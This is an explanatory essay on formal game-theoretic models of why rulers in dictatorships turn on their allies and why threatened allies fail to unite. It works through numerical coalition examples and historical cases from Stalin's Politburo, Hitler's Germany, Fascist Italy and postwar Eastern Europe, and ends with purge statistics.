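A new ruler cannot guarantee his allies' safety because nobody can make him keep his word once he has stopped needing them. Someone cheated by a business partner can go to court, but a ruler's allies would have to sue in courts that he controls. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) treats this lack of independent courts as an essential difference between dictatorships and democracies. In 1933, Hitler promised never to part with his conservative ministers. Only President Hindenburg could have held him to that promise, and he chose not to.

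Economists and political scientists study the problem with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Their models leave out the ruler's character. In them, he wants much the same things as a democratic politician, such as office and money, and he breaks a promise when he gains by breaking it.

### Who can expel whom

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin imagine a ruling group in which each member has a fixed amount of power, such as soldiers, votes or policemen. A subgroup can expel everybody else if it holds more than a set share of the group's total power, which in the simplest case is half. Expelled members get nothing and cannot return. The remaining members divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each gains when the group shrinks.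 Promises are not binding, so the members who survive one expulsion are free to carry out another.

Each member therefore has to look ahead. He should join an expulsion only if he will still be there when the expulsions stop.

Two members cannot rule together for long, because the stronger one expels the weaker. Three members can, as in a group whose members are named Three, Four and Five after their powers. Five cannot expel the other two, because their combined power is 7. Four and Five could expel Three, but Five would then expel Four. Four foresees this and refuses. Three refuses to join either of the others for the same reason. All three are safe, although none of them has promised anything. This is a self-enforcing coalition, a ruling group in which no subgroup is both able and willing to expel the others.

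Now a fourth member, Ten, joins. He is twice as strong as anybody else, but Three, Four and Five have a combined strength of 12, so they can expel him, and they can do it without fear because the three of them are safe together. Ten would like Four and Five to help him expel Three instead. They would be foolish to agree, because he could then beat them by 10 to 9. Even if he sincerely intends to spare them, he cannot prove it.

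With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest member is expelled instead. The table lists every group of three that could form in the two examples. All eight are strong enough to expel the fourth member, but only two would stay intact afterwards.

| Powers | Three who stay | Member expelled | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 | 10 | Nothing, because 5 is less than 3 + 4 = 7 |
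| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3 + 4 + 10 = 17 | 5 | Ten expels both, because 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3 + 5 + 10 = 18 | 4 | Ten expels both, because 3 + 5 = 8 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 4 + 5 + 10 = 19 | 3 | Ten expels both, because 4 + 5 = 9 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 2 + 4 + 7 = 13 | 10 | Seven expels both, because 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 2 + 4 + 10 = 16 | 7 | Ten expels both, because 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 2 + 7 + 10 = 19 | 4 | Ten expels both, because 2 + 7 = 9 |
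| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4 + 7 + 10 = 21 | 2 | Nothing, because 10 is less than 4 + 7 = 11 |

Ten has the same power in both examples but is expelled in only one. His safety depends on whether the other three would be safe from one another without him. Two and Four need Ten's protection against Seven, so they will not help to expel him. Two is still expelled, because Four, Seven and Ten are safe without him.

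Requiring a larger majority for expulsions does not necessarily keep everyone safe. Suppose a group needs more than 60 per cent of the total power to expel a member. In the example of 3, 4, 5 and 10, Ten's three rivals can no longer expel him, since their combined power of 12 is only 55 per cent of 22. But Three, Four and Ten can expel Five, because they hold 17 of the 22, or 77 per cent. Ten then has 59 per cent of the remaining power, which is just too little to expel the other two alone. Neither of them will help him expel the other, since the helper would be next. Expelling Three or Four instead would also have left the remaining members safe, but expelling Five leaves the most for everyone else.

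### Safe until somebody dies

In a group whose members have powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, everyone is safe at first. The member with 20 cannot expel anyone alone, because the other four have 22 between them. Those four could expel him, but the members with 3, 4 and 5 would then expel the member with 10, by 12 to 10, so the member with 10 refuses to take part. No one will help the member with 20 either, because after any expulsion he would be stronger than the rest combined and would expel them all. Even if only the weakest member were expelled, the other three would have just 19 between them.

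If Three then dies of natural causes, Four, Five and Ten together have 19 against Twenty's 20, and Twenty rules alone. The result is the same if Four dies (3 + 5 + 10 = 18), if Five dies (3 + 4 + 10 = 17) or if Ten dies (3 + 4 + 5 = 12), because it takes all four of them to hold Twenty back.

Something similar happened in the German parliament in March 1933, when the exclusion of the communist deputies gave the Nazis a majority of their own. The Nationalists disliked the communists, but the communists' seats had helped protect the Nationalists, because the Nazis needed Nationalist votes for a majority as long as those seats counted.

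Small differences in power can also decide whether a group is safe. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey by Egorov and Sonin (2026), shows that partners of almost equal power are safe in groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. In a group of seven, any four could expel the other three, but three of those four would then expel the fourth, who therefore refuses to join the first expulsion. Groups of five or six would break up in the same way. If all members are exactly equal, two partners cannot expel each other, so pairs are stable and the safe sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A group of seven is then unsafe, because four members can expel the other three without splitting further themselves.

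### Can a junta stop short of one-man rule?

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin returned to the subject in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009). They found that members of a junta, a group (usually of officers) that rules together after a coup, may stop short of personal rule if they care enough about the future.

The example of Three, Four and Five shows why patience matters. Suppose that the spoils arrive once a year and that the members need a year between expulsions. If Four helps Five to expel Three, his share rises from 4/12 to 4/9, or from 33 to 44 per cent, but Five expels him a year later. A patient Four will not give up a third of the spoils every year for 44 per cent of them once. He would accept only if he valued each year's income at less than a quarter of the previous year's. Few people are that impatient by nature, but a man who expects to lose his place soon anyway might accept.

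### Stalin's Politburo

The 2008 paper applies the five-member example to the Politburo, the committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin count 40 people who joined it, as full or non-voting members, between 1919 and 1952. Only 12 were still alive after 1952. The Politburo had 17 of the 28 dead members executed, and two others had killed themselves.

They compare the two suicides to the loss of Five. Mikhail Tomsky, a former trade union leader, shot himself in August 1936, and Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry, died in February 1937. Most of the executions followed over the next few years. Some of the victims had earlier supported the case against Nikolai Bukharin, another former member. A calmer period ended when Andrei Zhdanov died in August 1948, another natural death. Two of his rivals, Georgy Malenkov and Lavrenty Beria, then helped to destroy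 his followers.

Stalin, who corresponds to Twenty, then died in March 1953. His death left Beria in charge of the police, and Beria looked like the strongest man in the country. Within four months his colleagues had arrested him, and they had him shot that December. Egorov and Sonin's survey compares Nikita Khrushchev, Malenkov and Nikolai Bulganin to the three weakest members, who joined against Beria as Three, Four and Five join against Ten.

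Beria's fall fits well, but nobody measured these men's power. The numbers 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 were chosen to match what happened, and other numbers would give a different result. The suicides fit less well, because Tomsky had been out of the Politburo since 1930 and his death can hardly have changed the balance inside it. The three who removed Beria should also have been safe from one another, but Khrushchev forced Malenkov out as prime minister in 1955 and out of the party leadership in 1957, and Bulganin lost the premiership in 1958. Both men lived but lost their power. Khrushchev had spent those years putting his own supporters into party posts, so he was stronger than he had been in 1953.

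The idea that even Stalin needed partners has better support. Egorov and Sonin cite a history of his last decade by Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk, who describe a balance of power in which Stalin could not act without building a temporary coalition. In late 1952 he attacked two of his oldest colleagues, Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan, but his other colleagues resisted and both men outlived him.

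### How a ruler outgrows his partners

A ruler can use his office to gain more power, as Khrushchev did. The political scientist Milan Svolik puts this at the centre of his theory in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009). In the theory, a dictator shares power with a ruling coalition and can exploit his position to take more of it at the coalition's expense. Its members can try to deter him by threatening a coup.

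Suppose that winning a coup is worth 100 to the allies and losing one is worth nothing. If they have a 60 per cent chance of winning, a coup is worth 60 to them, and the dictator has to give them at least that much to prevent one. He then appoints one of his own men to command a regiment, which lowers their chance to 55 per cent. He can now give them 55, and they are still no better off rebelling. After ten such appointments their chance is 10 per cent and he can give them 10. Each appointment reduced their share by only 5, so no single one seemed worth a war.

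A dictator makes many of his moves in secret, and some of them look innocent. If his allies could see every move and knew what it meant, they might strike at the start. Gehlbach and colleagues explain that in Svolik's model, the allies' poor information combines with the commitment problem to let the dictator take power at their expense. If the allies rebelled over every suspicious appointment, they would start some wars for nothing, so they let some real power grabs pass.

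In *And Then There Was One!*, Svolik (2012) calls a dictatorship *contested* while the dictator's allies can still threaten him and *established* once they cannot. An established dictator may still keep his promises, but his allies have only his goodwill to rely on. Svolik's example is Stalin, who began as a minor associate of more famous revolutionaries, gradually defeated his rivals, and eventually brought the main Soviet institutions under his personal authority.

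This gives the allies a reason to attack while they still can, which makes them dangerous to the ruler even if he has done nothing yet. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo, 2023) studies when the two sides can avoid such a war. In this model, a ruler's power is his chance of beating the opposition in a fight. He occasionally gets an opportunity to raise it, up to a physical limit set by things like geography and military technology. At other times the opposition gets an opportunity to fight, but this happens less often as the ruler grows stronger.

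Peaceful sharing is possible only if the physical limit on the ruler's strength is neither very high nor very low. If it is very high, the ruler has too much to gain from growing stronger for anyone to believe his promises of restraint. If it is very low, sharing also fails, apparently because the opposition would have too little to fear from his growth to fight it, so he would go straight to the limit. In between, both sides can settle on a line that the ruler does not cross because he knows the opposition would fight if he did.

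Even then, the arrangement can fail, because unless the limit is fairly low, the two sides' suspicion of each other can cause the war they fear. If the opposition expects the ruler to grab all he can, it attacks at the first chance, and a ruler who expects an attack has good reason to grab all he can. Talking can calm these suspicions, but Luo finds that it also makes restraint harder for the ruler to commit to.

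Borgia and his captains were in much the same position in 1502, when each side had reason to strike because it feared the other.

### Why a winner replaces the people who brought him in

A ruler may also drop an ally because someone else will do the same job for less. This is the main idea of selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *selectorate* is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support he needs.

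A hypothetical country has a selectorate of 1,000 people and a winning coalition of 10. The ruler pays each of his 10 backers 100 a year, and they expect this to last another ten years, so staying loyal is worth 1,000 to each. A challenger who asks one of them to change sides needs his help to take power, but afterwards can choose any 10 of the 1,000 and will prefer those he trusts most. The defector has a 1 per cent chance of being among them, so he can expect 1 per cent of the 900 paid over the nine remaining years, which is 9. The challenger would therefore have to offer him more than 991 for the first year.

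If the ruler needed 500 of the 1,000, the defector would have an even chance of keeping his place. He could expect 450 after the first year, so an offer of just over 550 would be enough to make him defect. People in a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate are therefore the most loyal, because they are easy to replace. A winning challenger's allies face the same odds, because they have already given him what he needed and he can choose from the whole selectorate.

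The communists in Eastern Europe could replace even a party leader who thought himself indispensable, because they needed only someone who could use his party's name in the government. In Prague in February 1948, Gottwald replaced the ministers who had resigned with more obliging members of their own parties. In Hungary, Ferenc Nagy's successor as prime minister, Lajos Dinnyés, was also a Smallholder.

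The original theory mostly concerned rivals who challenge a leader within the existing rules. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2017), in *Political Succession*, added coups, rebellions, and shocks such as a leader's illness or a fall in revenue. In their model, a leader can respond with a purge, but he can also democratise, provide more public goods or give more private rewards. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, found that the longer leaders stay in power, the less they provide in total and the larger the share that goes to private rewards, such as chances for corruption. The size of the winning coalition had a larger effect than the leader's time in office.

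A ruler can replace an ally without killing him. In a separate model by Egorov and Sonin, each winner of a fight for power must decide whether to execute the loser. A loser who is spared may fight again, but a winner who kills gives whoever overthrows him more reason to kill him too, because nobody wants to be at the mercy of a man with that record. Either sparing or killing rivals can therefore become a lasting habit among rulers. Victor Emmanuel's government spared Mussolini in 1943, but Mussolini's puppet state did not spare the men it caught who had voted against him.

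### Councils, parties and legislatures

A ruler who cannot make believable promises has trouble finding supporters, so he too would gain from a guarantee. Myerson works out one he could give. In his model, the ruler of an island collects a steady income and must sometimes fight a challenger. He needs captains to fight for him and pays them out of the income afterwards. If he deals with each captain separately, none knows how he treats the others, so he can quietly stop paying some and keep only as many as he needs. The captains expect this, so only a few will join him.

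Myerson proves that such a ruler would be better off if he could bind himself to keep more captains. He can do this by bringing them together in a court or council. If he cheats one, the others find out, sometimes just by noticing that the captain is missing. They all stop fighting for him, and the next challenger wins. Myerson finds the same idea in the ancient Greek writer Xenophon, who attributed the success of Cyrus of Persia to his reputation for rewarding his captains.

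His formula also gives the largest total payment to the captains that a council can protect. Suppose the ruler's income is 100 a year, he discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, a challenger comes every five years on average, and the ruler wins half his battles when his captains fight. If he cheats them, he keeps the whole 100 a year until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 400 to him today. If he keeps his word, he has less each year but may survive the battle. The two choices are worth the same to him if he pays the captains a total of 40 a year, so he will honour promises up to that amount and break larger ones.

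The limit falls to 25 with a challenger every twenty years, and to about 8 with one every hundred years. The captains also ask for less when they expect fewer battles, but a ruler who expects no challengers would pay them nothing. The better an ally helps a ruler get rid of his enemies, the less the council can do for that ally.

Parties and legislatures can serve some of the same purposes as Myerson's council. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that they help allies see whether a dictator is keeping to the bargain, so the allies need not rebel on suspicion alone. But these bodies protect the allies only while they could still rebel if they found him cheating. Once he is strong enough to defeat them, they can still learn from the meetings what they are losing, but they cannot stop him.

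Parties, legislatures and similar bodies are very common in dictatorships. Boix and Svolik report that between 80 and 90 per cent of dictatorships had at least one party from 1950 to 1990. Sudduth's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow* reports that from 1946 to 2010, counting each country once a year, about 73 per cent had a ruling party and 78 per cent had a legislature. She also disputes the common view that these institutions make a coup less likely. It is unlikely that most dictatorships shared power in any serious way, so an ally learns little when a ruler sets up a council.

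The Left SRs had a body of this kind in the Soviet executive committee, where they could see plainly what the Bolsheviks were doing. But the Bolsheviks had a majority on the committee and controlled most of the armed force outside it, so this knowledge did not help the Left SRs. Mussolini's Grand Council did turn on him in July 1943, but by then the king and several generals were ready to arrest him.

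Allies can also look for a ruler who is too weak to cheat them. Egorov and Sonin describe a model by Sergei Guriev and Sonin in which rich oligarchs often prefer a weak dictator. A strong one could stop them from fighting over the spoils, but they fear he would take their property. In January 1933, the German conservatives thought they were dealing with a weakening Nazi party. But as Svolik describes, a weak ruler can use the office his allies give him to become strong.

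Some rulers avoid the problem by having no important partner. Gehlbach describes a model in which a dictator keeps no regular deputy if he doubts that he could win a fight against one, because the share of the spoils needed to prevent a coup would exceed the deputy's value to him. Gehlbach calls this the Idi Amin Principle, after the Ugandan dictator of the 1970s.

Former rebels are often better able to guarantee their allies' safety. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine argue that a leader who wins power in a long rebellion has to give his commanders real control of troops to win battles. After the victory, the commanders still have those troops, and they and the leader have years of experience with each other. Meng and Paine find that such regimes are usually very durable. This fits Luo's model, in which the two sides need to trust each other's intentions enough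 to settle on a line. It also fits Myerson's condition, because commanders with their own soldiers can punish a leader who cheats them.

### What the models leave out

The coalition model describes an extreme case in which promises have no force, as Egorov and Sonin note in their survey. They also warn that game theory is a tool for studying dictatorships, not a description of one. Real regimes share power more often than stories of palace murder suggest. Egorov and Sonin cite a study of governments in sub-Saharan Africa and China that rejects the idea that the winner takes everything, and another that found that African ruling coalitions are fairly large and represent ethnic groups in proportion. The coalition model allows large groups to be stable, so these findings do not refute it, but they count against any claim that a new ruler must end up alone.

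In the coalition model, members want only a share of the spoils, but many of the allies in the four historical cases had other aims as well. The Left SRs gave up their ministries over a peace treaty, which they would not have done if they had cared only about ministries. German conservatives helped Hitler destroy the communists and the unions largely because they wanted both destroyed. An ally with strong beliefs may join an expulsion that leaves him exposed, even if he has calculated the risk correctly.

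An ally usually does not foresee the danger, because he does not know exactly how strong everyone is. In the model, Three, Four and Five do know this and reason correctly, so none of them makes an alliance he will regret. Some of the real allies plainly regretted theirs. Papen badly misjudged Hitler, Giolitti badly misjudged Mussolini, and the Left SRs did not expect the Bolsheviks to defend the peace with Germany as they did. Rulers make mistakes too. Egorov and Sonin cite Daniel Treisman's study of democratisation since 1800, which found that a ruler's mistake brought it about in more than two-thirds of cases.

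Outsiders can also overturn the outcome predicted by counting each member's power. After the 1945 election, Hungary's Smallholders had enough seats in parliament to expel their partners, but the communists had the Soviet army behind them. If that army is added to the model as another member with enormous power, the model predicts that it would rule alone. In fact, the Soviets preferred to work through Hungarian communists, for reasons unrelated to dividing spoils, and kept the communists' rivals in office for as long as Stalin wanted to reassure the Western powers.

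The coalition model's most serious weakness as a guide to seizures of power is that it treats each member's power as fixed, when power shifts quickly during a seizure. An ally who had judged the balance of power correctly on 30 January 1933 was wrong by the end of February, after Göring had enrolled his auxiliary police in Prussia. Svolik and Luo allow for such changes, but their models have only two sides, a ruler and those who might rebel against him. The models assume that the allies decide together whether to fight, but the allies failed to do so in all four cases.

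## Why do threatened allies not unite in time?

Threatened allies often have enough combined strength to stop a ruler, but each may have reasons not to join the others while they could still succeed. If they can foresee their own removal, they should refuse the alliance or strike first. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026), an article on dictators' power grabs, starts from the puzzle of why they do not. Some ruling coalitions are too weak to resist a dictator who turns on them, but others have the means. Italy's liberals and Popolari could have voted Mussolini out until the election of April 1924, and the parties outside Hungary's Left Bloc still had a majority in September 1947.

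The allies may find each of the ruler's steps too small to fight over. Each may leave the risk of resisting to the others, or gain from their fall. They may also misread the ruler, or think every alternative to him is worse.

### Slices too small to fight over

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory between them. Territory that a state gives up in one round weakens it in the next. In each round, one state takes what it wants, and the other either accepts the loss or goes to war to reverse it. War harms both states and permanently eliminates the loser. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held before that round. Fearon suggests that the same approach could describe a dictator and an opposition group, or parties bargaining over an electoral system.

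Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler and an ally share power worth 100 a year and start with 50 each. The ally's chance of winning a fight equals his share of the power, and he loses 40 by fighting, whether or not he wins. The winner keeps the whole 100 every year. The ally values each year half as much as the year before, so winning is worth 100 + 50 + 25 and so on, or 200 in total. Fighting at once is therefore worth half of 200, minus 40, or 60.

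The ruler now demands 10. If the ally gives way, he keeps 40 this year and can still fight next year with a 40 per cent chance of winning. That later fight is worth 40, which he counts as 20 today. Giving way is therefore worth 60, the same as fighting now, and if the ruler asks for slightly less than 10, giving way is better.

| Ally's share | Value of fighting now | Value of giving up 10 |
|---|---|---|
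| 50 | 50% of 200, less 40 = 60 | 40 + half of 40 = 60 |
| 40 | 40% of 200, less 40 = 40 | 30 + half of 20 = 40 |
| 30 | 30% of 200, less 40 = 20 | 20 + half of 0 = 20 |
| 20 | 20% of 200, less 40 = 0 | Fighting is no better than losing everything |

After three concessions the ruler can take the rest without a fight. If he had demanded all 30 at the start, giving way would have been worth only 20 to the ally, who would have fought. The ally can foresee the whole sequence and still has no better choice than to concede, because at each step he would lose as much by fighting as he could gain.

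The more patient the ally is, the less the ruler can take at a time. If the ally valued each year nine-tenths as much as the year before, the ruler could take only 0.4 at a time instead of 10.

Fearon finds that whether concessions end in elimination depends on how much a small gain changes the odds of winning when the two sides are nearly equal. If it changes them a lot, the side that starts out stronger eventually eliminates the other completely or almost completely. The two sides usually settle at a stable and roughly equal division if the effect is small.

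The ruler must also be able to take power from the allies in small steps. Fearon gives the example of a river that protects one of two states. If the rival crosses it, the rival gains a sudden military advantage. The protected state may go to war rather than give up its bank, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to use that advantage. Powell (2006) shows that much the same mechanism leads to preventive wars, in which a country attacks a rival before the rival grows stronger.

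Control of the police gives a similar advantage in a seizure of power. The interior ministry that Hungary's Smallholders gave up in 1945 mattered far more than the deputies they expelled the following March. Fearon's model explains the expulsions better than it explains the loss of the ministry.

*Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation* (Cheung, 2024) offers evidence that real rulers proceed in steps. Cheung sorted the methods that 386 authoritarian leaders used between 1946 and 2004 into three main strategies and estimated how likely leaders were to move from one to another. The strategy a leader had already used helped predict the next one, more than outside circumstances alone could explain.

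One of Cheung's examples is Mahathir Mohamad, the prime minister of Malaysia, whose party had strong rules for keeping its leaders in check. From the mid-1980s he appointed his own people, changed the rules and created other channels for making policy. By the late 1990s he was strong enough to depose his deputy, his main challenger. This fits salami tactics, but it does not prove that other politicians tolerated each step because it was small.

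Fearon warns that his model has only two states, and that three or more could form coalitions. The model explains why a single ally gives way, but not why several allies fail to unite.

### Leaving the risk to others

Resisting a ruler is dangerous for those who do it, but if they succeed, everyone he threatens benefits. Each ally is therefore tempted to *free ride*, which means sharing in the benefit while leaving others to take the risk.

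Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping the ruler is worth 100 to each of three allies. Each ally who joins the resistance raises its chance of success by 15 percentage points, but takes a personal risk that is as bad for him as losing 20. He gains 15 and loses 20 by joining, so he stays out whatever the others do. All three reason this way, so nobody resists. If all three had joined, they would have had a 45 per cent chance of success, which is worth 45 to each of them and outweighs the loss of 20.

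Allies' failure to unite weakens the threat of rebellion, which Boix and Svolik regard as the basis of power-sharing in dictatorships. Kaire (2022) argues in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* that elites who lack cohesion may fail to check a dictator even when he shares a great deal of power with them.

Something like this happened in Italy after Matteotti's murder in 1924, when the opposition waited for the king and the king waited for parliament.

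Free riding is hard to prove, because an ally waiting for others to act looks much like one who is frightened or approves of the ruler. It is more likely in a large group, such as several hundred deputies, where one more person makes little difference. It cannot explain the inaction of an ally who could have stopped the ruler by himself, as President Hindenburg could have in the spring of 1933.

### Gaining from one another's fall

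Allies who free ride want someone else to stop the ruler. Other allies may prefer him to stay if his fall would leave them facing another dangerous rival.

In the coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, partners with powers of 3, 4 and 5 are safe from one another as long as their powers stay the same. Suppose instead that the strongest partner gains one unit of power a year, perhaps by putting his own men into the police. The other two have 7 units between them, so they can expel him in the first two years, when he has 5 and then 6, but not in the third, when he has 7. In the fourth year he has 8 and expels them both.

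Four would gladly remove Five early, because Four could then expel Three and rule alone. Three can see this, so he has no reason to help, even if Four would need a year to expel him. By helping in the second year, Three would get 3/7 of the spoils, or 43 per cent, but only once. By doing nothing, he gets 3/13 that year and 3/14 the next, or 23 and 21 per cent, before Five expels him, which is slightly more in total.

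Four could promise to spare Three, but nobody could enforce the promise. If Three and Four had 4 units each, neither could expel the other, so they could remove Five immediately without fearing each other. Threatened allies therefore find it easier to unite if they will be safe from one another afterwards.

Real allies can also gain directly from a partner's fall, as the German army did from the purge of the SA in 1934.

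### Misreading the ruler

Real allies, unlike those in these examples, have to guess what the others want and how strong they are, and rulers often mislead them. In 1945, for instance, Romania's communists hid their final aims from their coalition partners.

Allies may not be calculating at all. Song notes in *Trends in Political Science Research*, a review of work on elites in autocracies published between 2018 and 2025, that recent studies have put more weight on chance, routine and non-rational decisions. Giolitti's alliance with the Fascists in 1921 may have been partly routine, since he had long dealt with challengers by allying with them.

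Better information would not always have helped the threatened allies, because some rulers, like the Bulgarian communists who later hanged Petkov, had probably not yet decided what to do with their allies.

### Worse alternatives

An ally who expects the ruler to betray him may still stay because he expects worse from the ruler's enemies. Staying makes sense if he thinks he has a 50% chance of surviving under the ruler and a 25% chance under the other side. Many Italian liberals accepted the Fascists in 1921 because they feared the Socialists more.

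Waiting may also look safer than a revolt, even to an ally who expects the ruler to turn on him eventually, because a failed revolt could destroy him at once.

But allies can bring this situation on themselves. Each time they help the ruler remove another group, they lose people who might have joined them later, as the German Nationalists found in June 1933.

### Martin Niemöller's silence

Former supporters often say afterwards that they were deceived or afraid, which is less shameful than admitting that they wanted what the ruler did. The best-known confession of silence under the Nazis comes from Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor. He was a supporter of Hitler rather than an ally, because Hitler did not depend on him for power.

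Martin Niemöller welcomed the new government in 1933 and voted for the Nazis that March, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Martin Niemöller*. He turned against Hitler's church policy when Hitler backed a Protestant faction that wanted to exclude pastors of Jewish descent. At a meeting with Hitler in January 1934, Niemöller learned that the secret police had tapped his telephone. They arrested him on 1 July 1937, and he spent nearly eight years in prisons and concentration camps.

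The version of Martin Niemöller's lines that Ziemann (2023) considers most accurate begins, "First they came for the Communists, and I did not speak out". He says he kept silent because he was not one of them, and did so again when the Nazis came for the trade unionists and then for the Jews. When they came for him, nobody was left to protest.

Niemöller probably never spoke these lines in this form. Some websites trace them to a lecture he gave in July 1946, but Marcuse (2002) reports in *Der Weg ins Freie, by Martin Niemöller* that the published text does not contain them. In that lecture Niemöller described visiting Dachau, his former camp, in November 1945. A sign there gave the dates 1933 to 1945, and he realised that he had still been free when the Nazis first filled the camps with communists.

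Niemöller usually spoke about this in prose and without a fixed text, so the list of victims changed between lectures. Hockenos (2025), in *From Warning to Weapon*, finds no evidence that he ever used the rhythmic form, which developed in the early 1950s as other people retold the story. Ziemann adds that Niemöller's close associates settled the standard wording only in the 1970s.

In an early postwar speech that Marcuse translates, Niemöller recalled that he and his colleagues had thought of the communists as enemies of religion. He asked what would have happened if Germany's 14,000 Protestant pastors and their congregations had spoken out together in 1933 or 1934. He imagined that 30,000 or 40,000 Protestants might have died but would have saved tens of millions of lives. He refused to accept the danger as an excuse for silence.

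Ziemann argues that Niemöller actively resented people outside his own group, although the famous lines make him sound indifferent to them or too timid to defend them. Niemöller had spent years campaigning against "godless" communism and the socialist labour movement, and had held racial antisemitic views since 1918. In 1933 his sermons praised the Nazis for supposedly overcoming class conflict. The early speech supports Ziemann better than the famous lines do, because Niemöller gives hostility to the communists as a reason for his silence there.

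His confession also came partly in response to pressure from colleagues abroad. Hockenos describes how they urged him for months to acknowledge German guilt, and one told him that foreign aid depended on it.

### Comparing the explanations

Each explanation predicts that allies will resist in different circumstances, so the historical cases can help to test them.

| Explanation | When allies should resist | What happened |
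|---|---|---|
| Small slices | When the ruler takes a large, obvious step | Most of Hitler's remaining partners accepted the Enabling Act in 1933 and the killings of 1934 |
| Free riding | When one ally can stop the ruler alone | Hindenburg did not dismiss Hitler |
| Gains from others' fall | When they no longer profit from the removals | Hugenberg resisted when Hitler turned on the Nationalists, but few people supported him |
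| Misreading | When they understand what the ruler is doing | Hungary's Social Democrats foresaw that removing Pfeiffer's party would strengthen the communists, but gave way under pressure |
| Worse alternatives | When they find an acceptable replacement | Victor Emmanuel dismissed Mussolini in 1943 and appointed Badoglio |

Allies' gains from the fall of other groups best explain why they did not resist the early steps, when resistance would have been easiest. The Left SRs wanted the Constituent Assembly closed, Italian liberals wanted the Socialists out of local government, and German conservatives wanted the communists and trade unions destroyed. They therefore had reason to support these steps even without being deceived or afraid.

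This explanation is harder to separate from the fear of worse alternatives. A conservative who hated the socialists gained from their destruction and, because of that hatred, could not imagine governing with them. Misjudging the ruler made both problems worse, because allies who thought they could control him saw less danger in helping him against their rivals.

The removal of allies a few at a time and free riding, in which each ally leaves resistance to the others, explain the later stages better than the earlier ones. By then the remaining allies wanted to stop the ruler, but each was too weak to do it alone, and fear was often enough to keep them quiet.

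Allies do sometimes unite in time, as Stalin's heirs did against Beria in 1953. There were only a few of them, so each man's help mattered, and they had seen what the police could do to members of the Politburo. They could also remove Beria with a single arrest, before he could eliminate them one by one.

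## How often are former allies removed, and which ones survive?

The Left SRs, Ernst Röhm and Hungary's Smallholders are famous because their partners destroyed them, so cases like theirs cannot show how common such endings are. Historians have had less reason to write about allies who kept their posts and died of old age. Political scientists have tried to correct for this by listing the leading figures in many dictatorships and recording what happened to each. In a study that compared founders with later arrivals, dictators purged about a third of the founders.

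### Founders and later arrivals

In that study, Goldring and Matthews listed 572 people who sat on the main ruling bodies of sixteen dictatorships between 1922 and 2020. The bodies range from the Soviet Politburo, with 160 members over the years, to a four-man junta in Ecuador. They counted someone as purged when the dictator expelled that person from the ruling body and every other leading post. They compared first-generation elites, the founding members, with those who joined later.

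A later study by Goldring and Matthews covers 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that took power through coups between 1948 and 2000. They distinguished each coup's main organisers from other members, and army and security personnel from civilians.

| Group | Number | Purged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen regimes: first-generation elites | 145 | 46 | 32% |
| Sixteen regimes: later arrivals | 427 | 45 | 11% |
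| Coup regimes: officers and security chiefs who organised the coup | 82 | 14 | 17% |
| Coup regimes: other officers and security chiefs | 114 | 4 | 4% |
| Coup regimes: civilians who organised the coup | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Coup regimes: other civilians | 84 | 12 | 14% |

In a study of sixteen regimes, dictators purged founding members at three times the rate of those who joined later. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for age, military background, length of service and type of regime, and when they excluded any one regime. They found little evidence that founders faced a higher risk only in the early years.

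In the coup regimes, officers who had organised the coup, and so had shown they were willing to overthrow a government, were in much more danger than other officers. The study included only nine civilian organisers, too few to draw any conclusion about them, and five of the nine were Czechoslovak communists from 1948.

One of the officers was Gustavo Leigh, who commanded Chile's air force. He and the other commanders who overthrew President Salvador Allende in 1973 agreed to decide unanimously and to rotate the chairmanship of their junta. Augusto Pinochet, the army commander, took the first turn and then pressed the others to give up the rotation. Leigh resisted, and rumours spread that air force officers wanted to make him president. In July 1978 Pinochet expelled him from the junta and the air force. Most of the air force's generals lost or gave up their posts at the same time, but none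 fought.

A third probably understates how often allies in general are removed. The Soviet list begins in December 1922, more than four years after the Bolsheviks broke with the Left SRs, and partner parties without a seat on the main ruling body are not included. Resignations do not count as purges, though Hugenberg's ended his power. Some founders also escaped being purged because their regimes did not last long enough. One of the juntas in the coup study, Guatemala's in 1954, held power for two days.

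However, the researchers did not choose the regimes at random, and more than a quarter of the people in the larger study are from the Soviet Union. The comparison between founders and later arrivals is therefore more reliable than the one-third figure.

Dictators also punished founders and later arrivals differently. They imprisoned 23 of the 46 founders they purged, exiled 9, executed 2 and did nothing further to 12. Of the 45 later arrivals, they executed 20 and imprisoned only 8. Goldring and Matthews suggest that an exiled founder can cause trouble from abroad, as Trotsky did, while executing him may frighten his friends into a revolt. But they recorded only what happened within three years of a person's departure. Nikolai Bukharin lost his Politburo seat in 1929 and Stalin's police shot him in 1938, so his execution falls outside that limit. The figures therefore understate the danger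 of death for founders.

### When rulers purge

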